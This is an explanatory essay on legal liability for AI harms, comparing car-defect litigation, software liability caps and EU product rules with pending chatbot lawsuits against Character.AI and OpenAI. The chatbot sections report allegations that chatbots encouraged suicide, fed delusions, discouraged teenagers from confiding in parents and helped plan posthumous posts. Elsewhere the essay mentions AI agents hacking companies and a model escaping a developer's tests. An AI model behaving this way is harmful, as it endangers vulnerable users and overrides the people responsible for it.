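Lawsuits can also uncover defects that regulators miss. NHTSA twice decided not to investigate airbags that failed to open in some General Motors cars. While working on a suit over a young woman's death, a lawyer and an engineer discovered that the company had quietly changed the cars' ignition switch, which could slip and cut power to the airbags. General Motors began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims.

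Regulation seems to have improved car safety more than product liability did. Making AI safe would depend more on lawsuits than car safety did, because the US has no AI regulator comparable to NHTSA and consumers can't look up a crash-test rating for a chatbot.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee pressed the accelerator to go 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

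Both sides had good evidence, much of which appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee admitted that he knew the car wasn't self-driving and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV without warning him or braking. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot.

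The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safety features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). Tesla (2025) replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, adds that braking for objects beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. This is a fair objection to the third feature but a much weaker one to the first. Tesla already knew what kind of road the car was on, since it applied a lower speed limit there.

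In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. Tesla owes $42.57 million of the $129 million in compensation. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. According to Insurance Journal (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. In 2023 a California state jury had cleared Tesla in a case over a different fatal crash.

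Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut the total to about $170 million. Tesla also says it agreed on a cap with the plaintiffs before trial, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that the two sides disagree about how to calculate it. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March.

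The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Even without punitive damages, Tesla would owe more than $42 million despite bearing the smaller share of fault. It has kept settling other cases, including one that Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported in September.

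### Claims against robotaxis

A robotaxi company can't blame a crash on a customer's inattention, because the customer isn't driving. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. It also admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

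Waymo, Google's sister company, has had far fewer claims per mile than human drivers. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. Human drivers would be expected to cause 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance, while Waymo had nine and two. Waymo helped write the study, and two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large.

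Robotaxi companies have usually settled serious claims, so courts have had little chance to decide whether to compare a robotaxi with a careful human driver or with a safer possible design. The comparison with a human driver would generally be easier for the company to meet, because a car can drive better than most people and still have a flaw that its maker could have fixed cheaply.

### The driver's place when an AI agent acts

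An AI agent's closest equivalent to a driver depends on who is supervising it. A programmer who approves each command before the agent runs it is like McGee using Autopilot, and may be mostly at fault for approving a reckless one. The man who asked his agent for a place in a fitness class was more like a robotaxi passenger, because he chose the goal and left the agent to decide how to reach it. A business that runs the agent for its customers and decides which accounts it can use resembles a taxi company.

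*Benavides* suggests that a developer can't rely on terms of service that tell users to supervise their AI agents. If the developer's logs show that a user keeps approving actions without reading them, a jury may ask why it didn't lock that user out, as Tesla's critics asked about the strikeouts.

The split of fault matters most when the user can't pay the damages. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage, and a jury assigns 67% of the fault to a user with $50,000 and 33% to the developer. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share, so the victim would collect $3.35 million. Some states let a victim collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, and the developer would then have to try to recover the user's share from the user. Compulsory insurance reduces this problem for cars, but nobody has to insure an AI agent.

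### Cars and AI on the six features

| Feature | Person hurt in a badly designed car | Teenager harmed by a chatbot | Company hacked by an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose act | Usually a driver's, made worse by the design | The model's, in reply to the user | The agent's, its user's or both |
| Kind of harm | Bodily | Bodily | Mostly financial |
| Organized victims | No, until safety campaigners took up the issue | Barely | No |
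| Mostly lawful uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to pay | Good for carmakers, limited for most drivers | Good for large developers | Good for large developers, poor for most users |
| Who acted first | Courts, then Congress | Both at once | Neither yet |

Car cases are the closest match so far for the teenager's case, provided that courts treat a chatbot as a product. The hacked company's case is similar except for the kind of harm, since product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property. If courts or legislators extend product liability to agents, developers could pay for a larger share of the harm than carmakers ever have, because there would be no insured driver to pay first.

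## Software and the disclaimer of liability by contract

In 1960 a New Jersey court refused to let fine print defeat Helen Henningsen's claim over her Plymouth. Similar fine print still protects most software makers. When a bug costs a business millions, the business usually gets back no more than it paid for the software. AI companies now sell their models on much the same terms. But these terms offer weak protection when software injures someone, and they can't bind people who never agreed to them.

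### What a software license takes away

Most licenses supply the software "as is", meaning the maker promises little about how well it works. Two other clauses limit what the customer can collect if something goes wrong. One excludes *consequential damages*, such as profits lost while a system is down. The other caps the remaining damages, often at the fees the customer paid. An opinion from the US District Court for the District of Delaware quotes a contract between Chatham, a financial technology firm, and its customer Milhaus. The contract barred both sides from recovering lost profits and, with three exceptions, capped other damages at the fees Milhaus owed.

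Hyperdimensional points out that software customers have as little power to negotiate these terms as buyers of physical products once had. Courts still tend to enforce them, partly because the harm from software is usually a business loss rather than an injury. Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales. Under the code, courts presume that it is unfair for a seller to exclude damages for injuries from consumer goods, but they don't presume this for business losses.

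In the 1990s the construction company Mortenson used a Timberline program to prepare a bid, then discovered that a bug had made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent some customers a corrected version. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court held that Mortenson couldn't recover its loss, because the license excluded consequential damages.

### The rule on purely financial loss

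A customer with a weak contract claim might sue for negligence instead, but the *economic loss rule* usually blocks the suit. If a defective product costs its buyer money without injuring anyone or damaging other property, courts generally limit the buyer to contract claims. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that commercial buyers can negotiate a better warranty or buy insurance.

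A related rule limits negligence claims by strangers, who had no chance to negotiate a contract. In 2015 a well near Los Angeles began leaking natural gas, and thousands of residents moved out for months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for negligence. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that they couldn't recover lost income unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. Their suppliers and employees had lost income too, and the court saw no sensible way to limit who could recover if it allowed the businesses' claims.

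Doubts about whether code is a product have also helped software makers. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, in a case brought by two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court suggested, however, that faulty software might be a product. Few courts have had to settle the question for ordinary business software, because product liability doesn't cover purely financial loss.

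### A $10 million update

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company pays $200,000 a year for software that runs its warehouses. The maker sends out an update without testing it properly. Every warehouse stops for four days, and the company loses $10 million in profits. Nobody gets hurt. The company has four ways to recover some of the money:

1. It can sue for breach of contract. If it proves that the maker broke a promise, the cap limits its damages to $200,000. The maker will argue that it owes even less, because the license excludes lost profits.
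2. It can sue for negligence. The maker was careless, but the loss is purely financial, so a court will probably dismiss the claim.
3. It can sue for product liability, which fails for the same reason even if the court accepts that software is a product.
4. It can claim on its own insurance, which may cover part of the loss above a deductible.

The company and its insurer therefore bear at least $9.8 million of the loss.

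Some limit can reasonably be defended. If the maker had 1,000 similar customers, one bad update could cost it $10 billion, and it would have to charge all of them for that risk. The customer also knows better than the maker what a four-day stoppage would cost, and can keep a backup system. But a cap as low as the fees is harder to defend, because only the maker can test the update before sending it out.

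### The Y2K Act

Congress wrote much of this arrangement into the Y2K Act of July 1999. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so businesses feared that computers would fail when 2000 arrived. The Act required customers to give notice of a failure before suing, then usually wait up to 90 days for a reply and a repair. It also required courts to enforce contract terms in most cases and barred most negligence claims for purely financial loss. A defendant generally had to pay only its own share of the damages.

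The Y2K Act excluded claims for injury and death, and it covered only Y2K failures that happened before 2003. Few serious failures occurred, so courts rarely had to apply it. It is still a better model for temporary protection than Section 230, which has no end date.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. Gizmodo reports that Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel.

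Delta's June 2022 contract with CrowdStrike capped damages and excluded consequential damages. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike expects to owe less than $10 million, or under 2% of the $550 million. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of their help.

Delta sued in October 2024. To avoid the cap, it accused CrowdStrike of gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. Georgia courts generally don't let companies use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the claim proceed, noting Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass, which means entering someone's computer system without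 permission.

News outlets described the ruling differently. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its suit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasized the claims Delta had lost and suggested that the contract would still cap any damages. The ruling doesn't settle whether Delta or CrowdStrike is right, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. In a filing for the quarter that ended in April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. The case does not appear to have gone to trial since.

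Stranded passengers did worse, losing their case even though they had no contract with CrowdStrike and so faced no liability cap. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) explains that a federal law deregulating airlines preempted their claims for hotels, new flights and missed work. An appeals court agreed in May 2026.

Other losses went to insurers. United Airlines claimed on its own cyber insurance, which applied only after United had absorbed the first $50 million. One insurer, Homesite, has asked a court to rule that it owes nothing and alleges that United is trying to collect twice for the same losses (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). United replies that all its other insurers paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*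 (2026).

The outage still cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after insurance by the end of April 2026, according to its filings, including *Commitments and Contingencies*. But the company called its settlement offers to customers "immaterial" and expected insurance to cover them entirely. Its quarterly revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier, so the outage probably didn't drive many customers away.

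So far the contract pattern has worked much as the warehouse example suggests, and Delta's suit is its main test. If Delta proves gross negligence and collects hundreds of millions of dollars, software makers will have a strong reason to send each update to a few computers first.

### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Toyota Camry sped up. She pulled the parking brake, and the car left a long skid mark before hitting an embankment. The crash badly injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

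Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Michael Barr, an engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that one corrupted bit of memory could shut down the task that controlled the throttle. Nobody proved that this had happened in Bookout's car. In 2011 NASA engineers had found no electronic cause for sudden acceleration in Toyotas, though they couldn't rule one out.

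In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The two sides settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Toyota had won several earlier trials over sudden acceleration, but within two months of the verdict it began negotiating with hundreds of other plaintiffs, and it settled most of their cases privately.

No license protected Toyota from liability for its code. The code was part of a car, which is clearly a product, and the victims had suffered bodily injuries. Toyota also paid for some financial losses when it agreed to a settlement worth up to $1.6 billion in a separate class action by owners who said the scandal had lowered the value of their cars. They had sued partly under warranty and consumer protection law, which sometimes allows recovery despite the economic loss rule.

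*Bookout* is a useful precedent for a person injured by a robot or a medical device that runs on AI. It helps less with a chatbot, because a court may still question whether a chatbot is a product. An expert also couldn't find a chatbot's flaw by reading code, as Barr did, because most of a chatbot's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training. The expert would probably have to test how the model responds to similar conversations.

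### The EU's opposite course

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive stops companies from excluding their liability by contract. It applies to software and AI put on the market from December 9, 2026, including cloud services, but not to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

Suppose a chatbot released in 2027 encourages a German teenager to starve herself, and she ends up in the hospital. Her family would first have to show that the chatbot was *defective*, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court can consider who was likely to use the chatbot and how it might change by learning after release. If the company still controls the chatbot, the company can also be liable for failing to provide a safety update.

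The best evidence is probably in the company's logs and test results. If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. Reed Smith notes that courts must also be able to demand evidence in an understandable form. These powers are a big change in countries where companies rarely have to give documents to their opponents in a lawsuit, though American plaintiffs already have broad access to company documents.

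The court also presumes that the chatbot was defective if the company withholds evidence that it has to disclose, or if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, if the family shows that it is likely. The family doesn't have to explain how a neural network works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

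The *development-risk defense* protects a company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter. This defense looks weak in the teenager's case, because researchers have known for years that chatbots can encourage self-harm. It might succeed for a kind of failure that no researcher had seen before. Countries can choose not to allow the defense, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

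The company's best argument may be that the chatbot only gave her information, which the directive does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper that had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is different because the directive expressly covers AI systems, but judges will have to decide whether that coverage includes harm caused by words alone.

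The directive covers only some losses:

| Loss | Covered by the directive |
| --- | --- |
| Death, bodily injury or medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's home or belongings | Yes, whatever the amount |
| Loss of private data | Yes |
| Damage to the defective product itself | No |
| Property used only for work, or data used for work | No |
| A business's lost profits | No |

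A European company in the warehouse example would therefore get nothing from the directive and would have to rely on its contract and national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will likewise be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

Many countries will probably miss the deadline for writing the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on October 27, bringing the total to at least four of 27, and others may have finished in the autumn. Austria still had no government bill on December 4 (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

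A delay matters because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country adopts it. A victim in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely mostly on the older rules, although judges should interpret those rules in line with the directive where possible.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing over the careless development or use of AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did. National law would have decided which losses counted, so the proposal might have helped people with claims over discrimination or lost money, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover.

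The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, have revived the debate. On October 22, 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member from Sweden, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act.

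The Product Liability Directive already covers a phone charger or an AI system that hurts its owner. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, therefore made a poor argument for another law when she compared AI to a charger that explodes in someone's house. Her better argument is that a new act should cover testing and development. The directive applies to products on the market, so it might not help the victim of a model that escapes from a developer's tests.

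The AI Act doesn't fill that gap either, because it lets regulators fine companies but the fines don't compensate victims. New rules still seem unlikely soon, because the Commission, which normally has to propose EU laws, dropped its last proposal only a year ago.

### What AI companies promise their customers

American AI companies have mostly copied the liability terms of software contracts. In 2025 OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. Anthropic's business terms set the cap at the previous 12 months' fees. Companies that build on AI models can also pass the risk to their customers. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

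Copyright is the main exception. By early 2024 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all offered business customers an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the cost if a copyright owner sues the customer over a model's output. The promise usually excludes customers who turned off the filters or tried to copy someone's work. Customers were worried about such suits, and the developers could limit the risk with filters. Developers have been much less willing to cover the damage an AI agent might do, and customers often have to indemnify the developer if their own misuse leads to a claim.

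Hyperdimensional suggests more flexible contracts, which AI systems would negotiate for both sides. A developer might cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist but offer a hospital less, because a hospital's uses are riskier. In exchange, the contract would shield the developer from tort claims. This could work well for business customers, who would get a definite promise of payment instead of an uncertain lawsuit. People outside the contract would have more reason to worry, because even if it included compensation for them, both parties would save money by keeping it low.

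### Who is bound by the contract

Software developers' practice of limiting their liability by contract fits cases where an AI agent loses a business customer money. For example, a company whose AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100 chose the agent, accepted the developer's terms and could have limited the agent's spending. A US court would probably enforce the contract's cap on the developer's liability unless the company proved something like gross negligence or fraud.

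Disclaiming liability by contract works poorly against injured users. A teenager may have clicked "accept", but minors can usually cancel their contracts, and courts are reluctant to enforce disclaimers of liability for serious injuries. The AI LEAD Act would also restrict such disclaimers.

A company hacked by someone else's agent has no contract with the agent's developer, so the developer's liability cap doesn't apply to it. It may still lose because its harm is purely financial. Delta's trespass claim suggests a way around this, since the economic loss rule usually doesn't cover intentional wrongs. But the hacked company would have to show that a person or business intended the access, which may be hard if the user only asked the agent to book a fitness class.

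### Software contracts and AI on the six features

| Feature | Business with faulty software | Business whose own AI agent loses money | Company hacked by someone else's AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose act | The software maker's | The agent's, on the business's instructions | The agent's, its user's or both |
| Kind of harm | Financial | Financial | Mostly financial |
| Organized victims | No, but large customers can bargain | No, but large customers can bargain | No |
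| Mostly lawful uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to pay | Good for large makers | Good for large developers | Good for large developers, poor for most users |
| Who acted first | Companies through contracts, then courts | Companies through contracts | Neither yet |

The two AI cases look similar on most of these features, but they will probably end differently because only one victim agreed to a contract. For business customers in the US, the software pattern of disclaiming liability by contract already applies, and neither the courts nor Congress seems eager to change it.

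## Lawsuits over injuries to chatbot users

Terms of service have not stopped injured users and grieving families from suing AI companies. The first prominent American case ended in a private settlement in January 2026, and dozens more are pending against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. No jury appears to have decided such a case yet. The most useful ruling so far came from a federal trial judge in Florida.

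### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it to talk for months to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and he told the chatbot that he was thinking about suicide. In February 2024, he killed himself shortly after the chatbot urged him to "come home" to it.

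His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* explains that she argued Character.AI was strictly liable for foreseeable harm to minors and had also been careless. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, recounts that the founders left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot they had developed. Google rehired them in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal. Like the suits against Napster's investors, Garcia's suit named a company that could pay far more than the startup.

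Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages as speech and that its app was a service, not a product. It did not invoke Section 230.

On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the claims continue. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) should count as speech. She did let Character.AI assert its users' First Amendment rights, and the company could have raised the speech argument again later with more evidence.

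Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about defects in it, but not where she complained about the ideas it expressed. Under this distinction, a missing age check is a defect, while a character's opinions about death are ideas. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) therefore makes the ruling sound broader than it was.

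The judge also kept Google in the case. According to Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that represented Garcia, the judge found it sufficient at that stage for Garcia to allege that Google knew about the dangers and gave Character.AI significant help. Google might still have disproved these allegations at trial.

In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and the families in four related cases. They have not disclosed the terms, so other families considering lawsuits don't know what Garcia's claim was worth. Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings. The settlement set no precedent, and Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

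### Raine and the coordinated cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling them how he felt. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including two for defective design and two for missing warnings. Each pair has one claim under strict product liability and one under negligence, so the parents could lose on one theory and still win on the other.

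The Raines are seeking money, and they also asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, refuse to answer questions about methods of self-harm and warn users about psychological dependency (Godoy, 2025, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide*).

California courts can *coordinate* similar suits from different counties, so that one judge manages the shared issues before trial. They did this with the Los Angeles social media cases, then tried a few of them first as tests. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), proceeding No. 5431. Many of these suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions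 and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

The victims include adults as well as teenagers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the suits, based on a motion by the plaintiffs' side. Five are over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involve minors. Age checks and parental controls would not have protected the six adults.

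By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). He does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, and no trial date seems to be public.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. In June, Florida had become the first state to sue the company, over similar concerns.

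The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, fed paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, which Montana says violates its privacy law. Some of the complaints also cover AI agents that commit computer crimes.

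Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits closely follow the states' case against Meta, including the claims about hooking users and about children's data. The eight states have the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical.

As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the states don't have to prove that the company caused a particular person's injury. They also don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product. Iowa's consumer fraud law allows up to $40,000 per violation, so misleading 10,000 Iowans could in theory cost OpenAI $400 million.

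OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It also says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning or other productive purposes. These figures weaken the comparison with Instagram, where the states could point to hours of scrolling. They help OpenAI less against the claims about suicide, because the average can be low even though a few teenagers talk to ChatGPT all night.

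The states also have less leverage than they had against Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, and seven of the eight now suing OpenAI are Republicans. More states might join if a judge refuses to dismiss one of these suits.

### Violence by ChatGPT users

Some plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for what a user did to someone else. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT fed the son's delusions. Fortune (2025) called this the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The son's estate then sued over his suicide in federal court. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case while the state one continued, because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue (Daily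 Journal, 2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

The plaintiffs in two other groups of cases were injured or lost loved ones in mass shootings. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and a woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

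That defense is weaker in the second group. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account the previous year for "gun violence activity and planning" and then banned it, but did not tell the police because it saw no imminent threat. Victims' families filed seven suits in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of both negligence and selling a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September.

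American law usually doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The Tumbler Ridge families would benefit if a court extended this reasoning to a company whose staff had reviewed the account.

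Courts have good reasons to hesitate. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A system that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would send the police 90 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones. OpenAI's employees can check flagged accounts, but they will still make mistakes. People who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they would never act on.

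Plaintiffs can avoid this problem by arguing that ChatGPT should have refused to help plan an attack. Refusing would not require OpenAI to report anybody. A developer whose model helps with such a plan is more like the parking attendant who gives keys to an obviously drunk driver than like a bystander who fails to call the police.

It also matters whether the victim warned the company. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. A court can make such an order quickly because complying takes OpenAI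 almost no effort.

### The free-speech defense

AI companies can cite some strong precedents on speech. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". It held that the First Amendment protected the song. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a guidebook. It held in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because such a duty could discourage publishers from spreading ideas.

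The best reply is that a chatbot, unlike a book or a song, responds to one person, who may have just told it that he wants to die. Speech between two people can be a crime. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressuring her boyfriend by phone and text message to kill himself, and the state's highest court rejected her free-speech argument.

Courts have also held companies liable for words that led to physical danger. In the 1970s a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers chasing him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the station could have foreseen that its contest would make young people race.

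How well the speech defense works probably depends on what the plaintiff wants the company to change. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026. His family's suit objects both to what ChatGPT said and to what it helped him do. The suit accuses the chatbot of romanticizing the deaths of ancient philosophers, and his father told reporters that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions. The family also alleges that ChatGPT, at Mathias's request, helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

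| Complaint | Speech defense |
| --- | --- |
| The company didn't check the user's age | Weak, because an age check expresses no idea |
| The chatbot helped schedule posts for after the user's death | Weak, because the user had revealed his plan and the chatbot assisted him |
| The chatbot remembered past talks and imitated empathy to build attachment | Uncertain, because the tone of a conversation is part of what it expresses |
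| The chatbot discussed dark philosophical ideas | Strong, because the same ideas are in any library |

A family that makes several of these claims can drop the weakest and still go to trial. If courts allowed claims based only on ideas, developers might stop their models from discussing Seneca with anyone who seems sad.

### Proof that the chatbot caused the harm

In its November 2025 response to the Raines, OpenAI said that Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

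This argument has some force because so many people use ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide with it each week. Around nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so about 72,000 of the 800 million users would be expected to die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A death after a long conversation with ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence by itself that the conversation contributed.

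Courts applying traditional tort law have also often treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which breaks the link between a careless defendant and the death. A California appeals court set out an important exception in 1960, under which a defendant can be liable if its carelessness caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse. Lawsuits by families who blame a chatbot for delusions might fit this exception.

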